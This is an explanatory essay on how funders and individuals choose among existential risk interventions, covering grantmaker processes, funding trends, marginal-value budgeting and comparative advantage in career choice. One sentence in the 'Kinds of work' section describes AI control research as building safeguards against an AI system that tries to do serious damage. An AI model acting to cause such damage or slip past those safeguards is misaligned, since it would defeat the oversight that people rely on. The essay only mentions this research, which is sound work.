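# Comparative advantage and the choice of interventions in existential risk reduction

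## Existential risk work and who does it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Commonly discussed sources include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. People who want to reduce these risks have to decide what work to fund or do themselves. The same million dollars could sustain a small research group or train a class of newcomers, and someone talented at research might be equally able to advise a minister. Much of the reasoning about such choices comes from economics, including the principle of comparative advantage, by which people specialise in the work for which they give up the least other work.

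The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

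Many philosophers think that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable because extinction would prevent all later generations, who could vastly outnumber the people alive today. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of the risk undercut this claim unless the risk soon falls to a very low level. On his simplest model, if the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future is only that of four centuries like the present one.

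Funders often use the wider term "global catastrophic risks", which also includes disasters that would set civilisation back badly without ending it. Many of the organisations below work on both kinds of risk.

### Kinds of work

Some of this work is direct, meaning its own output reduces risk. Research institutes, the most familiar case, try to find out which dangers are real, how large they are and what would help. Epoch AI, for instance, collects data on how fast AI systems are improving and has begun to study their economic effects. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, describes a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Measurements like Epoch's lower risk only if somebody acts on them. A ministry that knows roughly what AI systems will be able to do in two years can write its rules in time, and a funder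 can move money before the need is obvious to everyone.

Technical protection addresses the risk more directly. Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving also supports, works on AI control, which involves developing safeguards meant to stop an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. If a safeguard works and a company adopts it, that company's systems become less dangerous.

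Outside AI, existential risk work includes simple measures such as storing food. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed larger food stockpiles as a possible measure, along with ways of safeguarding people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Open Philanthropy that grain stores or bunkers on Earth were probably better value than putting more people into space, at least over the coming decades. He added that governments would accept such preparations more readily if they also helped in ordinary disasters such as hurricanes and droughts.

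Policy work tries to change what governments do. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, aimed its 2025 programme on global catastrophic risks at defusing competition between the United States, Russia and China. One priority was to strengthen diplomatic channels. Two governments can use a working channel to clear up an accident or a false alarm before either escalates. Founders Pledge mostly pays other people to do this work, though it has helped create projects where it found none to support.

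Public advocacy tries to influence governments indirectly, by giving voters and journalists a reason to press them. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute is a non-profit, and the signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that such campaigners want public attention to offset the AI industry's growing influence. Advocacy is a borderline case of direct work, since a campaign that fails to change any law may still bring in new supporters.

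Movement building aims to increase the number, commitment or standing of people who care about a problem. Field building is a narrower form that trains and places specialists and sets up the institutions where they work. Campos and Schiff give the example of MATS, a non-profit whose six-month programmes pair candidates with experienced mentors who teach them AI safety research. Any benefit comes later, through other people's work. Ten years of useful research by a trainee could easily outweigh whatever the mentor would have written in those six months, but the training adds nothing if the trainee ends up in an unrelated job.

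Grantmakers decide which of these activities get money. One of them, Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Like many funders and organisations in this area, it has roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Grantmakers lower risk by finding projects that would otherwise be underfunded, and sometimes by starting projects themselves. Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after first speaking to its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks philanthropy has a natural role here because governments move more slowly. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley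 $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he added that regulators could later hire the experts whom donors had supported.

All of these accounts are theories about how the work should succeed, and they are hard to check. An environmental charity can measure water quality or carbon emissions. But extinction, as Campos and Schiff observe, could happen only once, so nobody can learn from past failures, and if it never happens, it is hard to tell which efforts deserve the credit. Grantmakers therefore rely on indirect signs of success. Which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about the danger, so people who share the goal can disagree widely about strategy.

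### Who does the choosing

Donors have the most freedom, because they can fund several kinds of work at once and change the split the next year. But somebody has to judge the proposals, and that takes skilled labour. Coefficient Giving describes staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on what it can achieve.

An organisation has less room to choose its role, because its staff, reputation and contacts suit some tasks much better than others, but it can still change course. BlueDot Impact started in 2022 as a training organisation for AI safety and began to make grants at scale only in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders, shows that BlueDot had given out $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by 1 November that year. In September, it also took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. BlueDot already trained newcomers, so it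 was well placed to judge which of them to support, though staff who review applications have less time to teach.

A person choosing a job has even less room to divide their effort, since most people can hold only one full-time post. The main question for them is who would do the job if they turned it down. A Coefficient Giving staff member argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when a strong candidate declines a post there, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one, and that millions of dollars may then go unspent for another year. An employer short of staff has a motive to make its vacancies sound important, but it also knows best how many posts it failed to fill. The candidate would still need to check that the shortage persists, since Manifund noted that Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles by 15 October 2026.

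### Five terms from economics

Suppose a charity kitchen has one stove. One cook can make 60 meals in an evening, two can make 100, three 120 and four 125. A team of four averages about 31 meals per cook, but the fourth cook adds only 5. The good done by the last unit added is called its marginal value. Here the marginal value falls from 60 to 40, 20 and then 5 as cooks are added. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort in an activity adds less than the one before.

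If the kitchen buys a second stove, the fourth cook adds 30 meals instead of 5. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that more of one input makes another input more valuable. A kitchen with too few stoves gains little by hiring more cooks, however good they are.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without a given contribution. In the single-stove example, if a volunteer on the waiting list would have taken the fourth cook's place and made 4 of her 5 meals, her evening of cooking made a difference of one meal. The kitchen might also need a driver to keep 20 finished meals from going to waste, and she might be the only person free who can drive. Her opportunity cost of cooking, which is the value of the best alternative she gives up, would then be those 20 meals, so she should drive.

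Campos and Schiff apply the same reasoning to research. If Alice wins a grant to study a question that ten other teams are also studying, they may well find her results without her. The grant would then achieve much less than you would think from her published papers, and the money could also have gone to Bob.

Impact is harder to judge in existential risk work than in a kitchen, where everyone can count the meals. Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed, which sped up AI progress and raised the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, or raised funds a little earlier, so the grant barely changed the pace of AI and may have given Open Philanthropy a say in how carefully the company worked. OpenAI's later record cannot settle whether the grant did good or harm, because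 that depends on what would have happened without it.

### From a few million dollars to more than a billion

Because of diminishing returns, advice about where to give the next dollar depends on how much funding is already there. Existential risk work had very little funding in February 2014. Open Philanthropy found seven organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks as a whole, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, with about $1.1 million a year each, were the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI.

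The survey was quick and relied mainly on documents and on conversations with two people, both of whom worked at organisations on the list. It also left out most work on single risks, which could be much larger. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, for example, made about $10 million in grants in 2011, chiefly on climate change. The 2014 figures therefore cover a small community that dealt with catastrophic risk in general, not the world's total spending on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

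The broadest current count is Manifund's bulletin, whose 1 November 2026 version lists thirteen funders with expected grants for the year totaling about $1.85 billion. This figure covers only philanthropic grants for AI safety. It excludes biosecurity, to which Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million by September, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Many of the entries are estimates. For example, Manifund lists $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, although the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI resilience grants. Some money is also counted twice, once when Coefficient Giving grants it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot regrants it, but Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture much.

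The totals for 2014 and 2026 count different things, so an exact growth rate would mean little, but funding has clearly grown. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a $160 million grant for Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. That grant is more than seventy times what the two largest groups of 2014 had together for a year. Most of the growth is very recent, since the recorded 2025 grants of the funders on Manifund's list total only about $570 million.

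Risks other than AI have had a smaller share of the increase. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes 86 per cent of it to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. That split rests on one person's reading of 89 organisations' websites, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many of the classifications were wrong. Jacco's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same for other catastrophic risks. One reader doubted that funding for the other risks had held steady. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had been forced to downsize massively, the reader wrote,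 and two of the seven organisations from the 2014 list had shrunk as well.

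## How a funder compares interventions

A foundation worried about engineered pandemics has to judge whether they deserve its money more than other risks do, work out which kinds of project would help, estimate what one more dollar would add to each, and find someone who can spend that dollar well. Then it approves or rejects the grant. In practice, grantmakers move back and forth between these steps, since a good proposal often arrives before anyone has planned for it.

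### Choosing a problem

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. A problem is neglected if few other people spend money or effort on it, and tractable if extra effort would make real progress. Coefficient Giving said in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it had used these three factors from the start to choose its areas of work, because some problems offer systematically better opportunities than others.

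A funder can turn the factors into a calculation by defining each one as a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the funder multiplies the three ratios, "percentage of the problem solved" cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels for the same reason. The result is the good done per extra dollar, which is what the funder wants to know.

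Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem does 200 units of good, that a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.02 per cent of it, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. Another $1 million is a 10 per cent increase, so it solves 0.2 per cent of the problem and does 40 units of good. If the world already spent $100 million and tractability were the same, the extra million would do only 4 units of good.

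Funders rarely have all three numbers for a real problem. In its 2014 survey of global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. It based its figure for natural disasters on the fossil record, which shows five mass extinctions in about 540 million years. That is roughly one every 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century, but Open Philanthropy would have readily believed a figure ten or even a hundred times higher or lower. It had a fair idea of neglectedness, having found seven small organisations. But it admitted that it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce the risk, so it had no value for tractability and the three numbers could not be multiplied.

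The framework works best for whole problems and can mislead a funder who applies it to a single intervention. For example, a plan to stockpile respirators for a pandemic looks crowded if "resources" means everything the world spends on pandemic preparedness, and neglected if it means only spending on such stockpiles. The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness would be the same either way if the funder redefined the first two to match, but someone who scores each factor separately can easily forget to do this.

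An intervention may also be neglected because it doesn't work. This is less of a concern for a field as broad as pandemic preparedness, which probably includes some good projects, so a lack of money suggests that good ones are going unfunded. A single project, such as a bunker, may also achieve nothing until it is fully funded. A funder with a specific plan and budget can skip the three factors and estimate the good done per dollar directly.

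### From a plan to a budget

To make that estimate, the funder needs a theory of change, an account of the steps by which a project would lower the risk. Suppose a grant pays analysts to draft a rule that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The analysts have to produce a workable draft, the government has to adopt it, the companies have to comply, and the screening has to stop an attack that would otherwise have happened. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has about a 6 per cent chance of working. These percentages are invented, but writing out the steps helps a funder see which one to investigate.

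A large funder may hold several theories of change at once. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its funding across work that seems useful in many possible futures.

The marginal value of a project can change quickly. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical. A shortage of promising research directions had been holding the field back, but the main limits were now funding and talent. The team published a detailed call for proposals, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

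The funder also has to ask how much money a project can use well. An organisation has room for more funding if it can use extra money at least as well as the funder could use it elsewhere. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, investigators ask potential grantees how they would use grants of different sizes. An applicant who explains what $200,000 would buy, and what a further $300,000 would add, is describing part of how returns diminish as the grant grows.

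The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives estimates of this kind for dozens of organisations. After its 2025 grant round, the fund simulated how its evaluators would have allocated another $5 million or another $15 million. Metaculus, a forecasting website, would have received $90,000 of the extra $5 million but only $100,000 of the extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have gone from $220,000 to $1.21 million. The evaluators apparently thought METR had far more room for additional funding. Part of METR's increase may come from the simulation itself, because the fund divided the last $10 million among evaluators by a simpler rule.

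### Making the last dollars equal

A budget does the most good when the last dollar does equal good in every activity that receives money. If the last dollar spent on research does less good than another dollar would do in advocacy, the funder can do more good by moving money to advocacy until the two are equal. An activity gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. Berger describes this as Coefficient Giving's usual way of thinking, within its areas of work and sometimes across them.

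Suppose a donor can support research, movement building or advocacy, and wants to maximise their combined value. The value of each activity is a·ln(total spending in $ millions), where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a weight. An extra million dollars then adds value of about a divided by current spending in $ millions, so the value of the next dollar falls as spending rises.

| Activity | Weight (a) | Already spent | Value of the first extra dollar, per $1m | Share of a $15m gift |
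|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | $30m | 0.2 | $2.7m |
| Movement building | 3 | $10m | 0.3 | $6.4m |
| Advocacy | 2 | $5m | 0.4 | $5.9m |

A donor with less than about $1.7 million should give everything to advocacy, where their first dollar does the most. A gift of that size brings total spending on advocacy to about $6.7 million, at which point the next dollar there is worth 0.3, the same as in movement building. A larger donor should split the rest between advocacy and movement building until the next dollar is worth 0.2 in both. Research receives money only if the gift exceeds $10 million.

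A gift of $15 million brings total spending to $60 million. The last dollar spent on each intervention is equally valuable when the three totals are in the ratio 6:3:2, which gives $32.7 million for research, $16.4 million for movement building and $10.9 million for advocacy. Subtracting what others have already spent leaves the shares of the gift shown in the table. Research gets the smallest share despite having the largest weight, because other donors have already paid for most of its total.

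This split adds about 3.56 units of value, compared with 2.77 from giving all $15 million to advocacy. Three equal gifts of $5 million would add 3.53, within 1 per cent of the best result. A donor who gets the split somewhat wrong therefore loses very little, as long as the weights are right.

All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real weights. Doubling the weight on research to 12 would raise its share of the $15 million from $2.7 million to about $12.4 million, and movement building would get only about $0.6 million. Current spending is easier to find out, though the figure depends on what one counts and what other funders do next.

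Nobody knows the shape of the curves either. The logarithm is right if each 1 per cent increase in spending solves the same share of the problem. In that case a is importance multiplied by tractability, and dividing it by current spending accounts for neglectedness. Adding the three values is valid only if the activities don't affect each other. If research needs trained people, more movement building would make research money more valuable, and the best split would change.

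The rule can also miss projects that need a large sum before they do anything. Suppose a new institute would do 2 units of good with $4 million and none with less. Its first dollar does no good, so a donor who compares only first dollars will never fund it. But the donor with $15 million could move $4 million to the institute from the other activities, losing about 0.76 units there and gaining 2 from the institute.

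Berger reports that for many of Coefficient Giving's best grants, staff had to recruit a founder or help set up an organisation before there was anything to fund. The eventual grants were far better than the minimum standard. He wants staff to do more of this early work, though at first it takes a lot of time for each dollar granted. He also warns that funders who take charge of a whole problem can start treating grantees like subcontractors. A funder who supports whatever is good enough leaves more room for grantees to use their own knowledge.

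### How three grantmakers decide

At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant starts when an investigator finds a promising person or organisation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks into the plan, its likely difficulties and its budget, which usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then makes a fuller case to a manager and senior leaders, who normally decide within two weeks. A partner foundation then carries out the legal checks and pays the money. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reach this stage go ahead.

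Under this system, staff mostly compare each proposal with their idea of a good enough grant, and they seldom see all the alternatives at once. A call for proposals makes comparison easier. One Coefficient Giving team, which supports groups that encourage people to give effectively, held its first call in 2025, received about 40 applications and recommended 11 grants. The team noted in Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* that the call let it compare the options side by side and find organisations it would otherwise have missed.

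The Long-Term Future Fund, which raises money from donors and supports many small projects, uses scores. One fund manager studies the benefits, drawbacks and cost of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. In August 2023 that threshold was 2.9, up from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

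A single threshold is a practical version of the equal-value rule. If the scores reflect good done per dollar, the weakest research grant that passes does about as much good per dollar as the weakest training grant. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund also tried to show donors what their money would buy by listing lightly fictionalised projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. Extra donations would pay for projects of about that quality or slightly lower, so a list of the fund's best grants would have made those donations look more valuable than they are.

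The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the views of several evaluators, called recommenders. In its S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, estimating how valuable the next dollar would be and how that value would change as the applicant received more. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to rely on each one. In outline, a computer program then allocates the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to that recommender's best remaining option.

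The S-process can give a very different result from averaging. Suppose Ana rates the next dollar for a project at 10 and Ben rates it at 0, while both rate a rival project at 6. A committee that averages scores will choose the rival, because its average is 6 and the first project's is 5. In the S-process, Ana can use her share of the money to fund the first project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

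The 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three groups, for a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, got $1.42 million from the main track, $77,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the fairness track. PIBBSS, a research group on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, got about $1 million from the freedom track and only $12,000 from the main track. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a recommender has less reason to support a group that somebody else has already funded. The fund also included an artificial recommender, which averaged everyone's curves and allocated only about a tenth of the money.

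Tallinn's judgement still matters a great deal, since he decides how much to rely on each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The freedom track's recommendations came to almost $14 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The choice of recommenders matters too. In its guidance for the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that recommenders change every time, so new people with different opinions would probably read their application.

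### Why the estimates are weak

None of these procedures can make up for the lack of feedback about existential risk. Suppose a programme halves the annual risk of extinction from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which would be an extraordinary success. Humanity would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next 50 years, compared with 90 per cent without the programme. Survival over those 50 years would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the programme worked.

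The indirect signs that funders use instead, such as published papers, media coverage or the careers of people who finished a course, can mislead even when everybody is honest. MATS, an AI safety training programme, reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and some of these able, motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway. A programme could raise its placement rate by choosing more people who would have entered anyway, but it would then make less difference. Researchers who know that a funder counts papers also have a reason to split one finding into three papers.

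Some work may increase the risk. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because it was seriously unsure whether the effects had been good or bad. Campos and Schiff report a worry that the programme had created opportunities to speed up AI progress. Grants for research at AI companies are hard to judge for the same reason, since their effects may depend on the intentions of a company's leaders or on which technical advances turn out to be dangerous.

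Even a moderate chance of harm greatly reduces a project's expected value. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected value is only a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. Relying on one enthusiastic evaluator is especially risky when a project could do harm, because the evaluator most eager to fund a harmful project is likely to be the one who has misjudged it most. Averaging many evaluators' estimates offers some protection against that mistake, but it also filters out unusual projects that only one person understands.

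### How funders respond

Some funders accept that most grants will achieve little and hope that a few will achieve a great deal. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm, which can profit from a few successes among many failed start-ups. Its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication beyond academic papers and dense blog posts. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the team did this partly to learn whether such videos could have an impact. A grant can be worth making for what people learn from it, even if the project fails, provided that somebody acts on the result. Funders also pay for research on strategy, and many divide their money among approaches so that one wrong assumption does not undermine all their grants.

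Coefficient Giving follows up on most grants with a phone call or a short form, commonly every six months. It does not ask for formal written reports by default, though the law requires them for some kinds of grant. When a grantee is eligible for renewal, an investigator reviews its progress before recommending more money. That gives staff a regular chance to correct a mistake, but reviewing only renewals would miss projects that ended after one grant.

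Funders have also looked back at individual grants. In his letter, Berger describes a $250,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. This is good evidence that an early grant can help a project grow, but much weaker evidence about the average early grant, since Berger chose the example because it had succeeded.

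The letter also lists the organisation's biggest achievements in different fields. For global health, Coefficient Giving estimates that its grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. For AI, it points to researchers and organisations whose work has shaped the field, but does not estimate how much the risk has fallen.

The Long-Term Future Fund has published reports on its grants and a grant database. A former manager wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications increased enormously. The manager had no particular reason to think the quality of its grant decisions had declined, but this was an impression rather than a measurement.

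A fairer test would include the failures and compare grantees with similar people who got no money. The Long-Term Future Fund is well placed to try this because its scores identify the applicants who narrowly passed or missed the funding threshold. If those who passed did much more safety research than those who missed it, the grants probably changed their careers. The fund would still have to judge whether that research made people safer.

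## The logic of comparative advantage

What an hour of work achieves depends on who does it, whereas a donation buys the same research whoever gives it. People choosing between jobs therefore have to consider their own skills as well as the needs of the field. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which economists first worked out for trade between countries, they should take the job where their advantage over the other people available is greatest, or their disadvantage smallest. This may not be the job they are best at, which is the one people are commonly told to choose.

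### Cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo gave the standard example in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book. He imagined that England and Portugal needed different numbers of workers to make the same quantity of cloth or wine in a year.

| Country | Workers needed for the cloth | Workers needed for the wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour for each. But Portuguese workers who weave cloth cannot tend vines at the same time, so Portugal gives up 90/80, or about 1.13, units of wine for each unit of cloth it makes. England gives up only 100/120, or about 0.83, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth, and Portugal has it in wine.

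If each country makes one unit of each good, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170, and together they produce two units of cloth and two of wine. If all the English workers make cloth and all the Portuguese workers make wine, they produce 2.2 units of cloth and about 2.13 of wine. Both countries can then have more of both goods. If England instead made only wine and Portugal only cloth, they would produce about 1.89 units of cloth and 1.83 of wine, which is less of both goods than they produce without specialising.

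*Beyond Ricardo* (Costinot and Vogel, 2015), a review of modern trade models, expresses comparative advantage as a comparison of ratios. England has the comparative advantage in cloth if its productivity in cloth divided by its productivity in wine is higher than the same ratio for Portugal. The models assume that output rises in proportion to labour and that workers and capital cannot move between countries, but neither assumption can be relied on in existential risk work.

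### Two people and two jobs

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tried to apply the idea to people who want to do good. In 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie and Dave can each do either research or outreach, with these results:

| Person | Impact in research | Impact in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

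With unlimited places, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Neither needs to know anything about the other.

Now suppose that a second person in the same role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8 units of impact. If they swap roles, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is the better researcher. Doing research instead of outreach would reduce Carlie's impact by 5 units, but it reduces Dave's by only 3.

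80,000 Hours says that Dave therefore has a comparative advantage in research. It defines comparative advantage as the job in which someone has the most impact once people can coordinate, which differs from the textbook concept. For each unit of research, Dave gives up 4 units of outreach, but Carlie gives up only 3.5. By Ricardo's test, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research, even though the best plan assigns Dave to it. The article also says that Dave is 50 per cent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 per cent as productive in outreach. It treats those percentages as a measure of "personal fit", but they make the same comparison as Ricardo's ratios.

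The two tests give different results because they measure opportunity cost in different units. Ricardo's test uses the opportunity cost per unit of output, which makes sense if a country can move workers one by one until it produces enough cloth. A post that only one person can fill is all or nothing, so the relevant measure is the opportunity cost of putting that person in it.

Economists call this an assignment problem. James Heckman gives an almost identical example in his lecture notes, *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”* (2023). One worker would produce 1 at the first firm and 9 at the second, and another would produce 2 and 11. The first worker has the comparative advantage at the second firm, because 9/1 is more than 11/2. But if each firm can take only one worker, total output is highest when the first worker goes to the first firm, at 12 instead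 of 11. If the second firm could take both, they would produce 20. Heckman concludes that opportunity cost is the basic principle and that comparative advantage is only sometimes consistent with it.

Comparing differences works only if all four numbers are on the same scale. If research is four times as valuable as 80,000 Hours' table implies, Carlie would produce 8 in research and Dave 4. Then Carlie should do research and Dave outreach, for a total of 12, compared with 11 if they swapped. Ricardo's test gives the same answer whatever the scale, because multiplying a column by four doesn't change the order of the ratios.

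### When each job makes the other more valuable

Research and outreach may also be complementary, because a finding has no effect if nobody hears about it, and outreach staff need findings to pass on. A simple model multiplies total research by total outreach, so the product is zero if Carlie and Dave choose the same job.

With the same table, the best assignment now reverses. Carlie in research and Dave in outreach produce 2 × 4 = 8, while the other arrangement produces 7 × 1 = 7. Ricardo's test gives the right answer here. Dave should do research only if his research times Carlie's outreach is more than her research times his outreach. Dividing both sides by the two outreach figures turns this into a comparison of Dave's ratio of research to outreach with Carlie's, which is Ricardo's test.

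The appendix to the 80,000 Hours article also multiplies the two inputs, but it concludes that Dave should do research because its table lists his outreach as 3, not 4. The product is then 7 × 1 = 7 with Dave in research and 2 × 3 = 6 with him in outreach. Dave also gives up 3 units of outreach per unit of research, less than Carlie's 3.5, so both tests put him in research. The article does not explain the change, which obscures the fact that the answer in the original example depends on how the two jobs combine.

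Who should do what depends on the differences between each person's outputs when the number of places is fixed, and on the ratios between those outputs when the inputs multiply each other.

### A general rule

Most people join a field with hundreds or thousands of workers, where one more person barely changes the totals. Let r be what someone would produce in research and o what they would produce in outreach. If one more unit of research is worth V_R and one more unit of outreach is worth V_O, the person adds r × V_R by doing research and o × V_O by doing outreach. They should do research when

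r/o > V_O/V_R.

The left side depends only on the person. The right side is the same for everyone and depends on what the field needs.

With 100 Carlies and 100 Daves, and value still equal to total research times total outreach, putting every Carlie in research and every Dave in outreach gives 200 units of research and 400 of outreach, for a value of 80,000. Another unit of research would add 400 and another unit of outreach 200, so the right side of the rule is 200/400, or 0.5. Carlie's ratio is lower, at 2/7, or about 0.29, so some Carlies should switch to outreach. As they do, research becomes scarcer and the right side falls. The best plan keeps 79 Carlies in research, for a value of 86,426. Every Dave stays in outreach because his ratio, 0.25, is still below the right side.

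Ricardo's ratios therefore determine who should go into research first, and demand determines how many should follow. In a large group, this holds even without complementarity. If value is the square root of total research plus the square root of total outreach, then with one Dave and one Carlie, Dave should do research and Carlie should do outreach. But with 100 of each, about 35 Carlies and no Daves should do research. A strict limit on places is an exception, because differences then matter rather than ratios, however large the group is.

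In labour economics, the model of people choosing work in this way goes back to a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy about workers who choose between hunting and fishing. According to *Comparative Advantage* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, who hunts and who fishes depends on how skill is distributed, how each activity turns skill into pay, and whether good hunters also tend to be good at fishing. Workers in Roy's model learn from wages how much their output is worth, but someone trying to reduce existential risk has to estimate V_R and V_O.

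*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (Ben West, 2022) describes the mistake people make when they forget the right side of the rule. West had met candidates for jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism who thought they should stay with their employer because they were the best in the world at optimising its obscure database. They considered the supply of labour but ignored the demand for it. Suppose such a person could do 100 units of database work or 1 unit of graphic design. If a unit of design for a charity is worth 500 times as much as a unit of database work, they should become a designer, even if they would be a mediocre one.

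West thinks the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. In his view, it is useful mainly when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, which is rare. He thinks other candidates should apply and let the employer compare them, because the employer can see who else wants the job. This advice seems right for someone considering a vacancy, but it is less helpful to a student deciding what to train in, since no employer has compared the candidates yet.

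### Earning to give

Some people take a well-paid job so they can donate much of their salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. 80,000 Hours compares this with direct work in a second example, where a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and every direct worker costs $2 to employ.

| Person | Value produced in direct work | Donation from earning to give |
|---|---|---|
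| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all 30 Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work, which produces 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who together produce 60 units. The Daves should therefore earn the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much as a Dave.

Because one column is in units of value and the other in dollars, we compare direct workers by the value they produce per dollar they cost the community, not by the difference between the columns. A Carlie who moves from earning to direct work costs $6, the $4 she would have donated plus her $2 salary, and produces half a unit per dollar. A Dave costs $4 and produces a quarter of a unit per dollar. The whole community could raise at most $180, so at half a unit per dollar it can't produce more than 90 units. If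 each Carlie could donate more than $10, though, direct work by Daves would be cheaper per unit.

A high salary is weak evidence that someone should earn to give. 80,000 Hours reports that some people in direct work could have donated more than $500,000 a year, so a person who earns far more than average might still have a comparative advantage in direct work.

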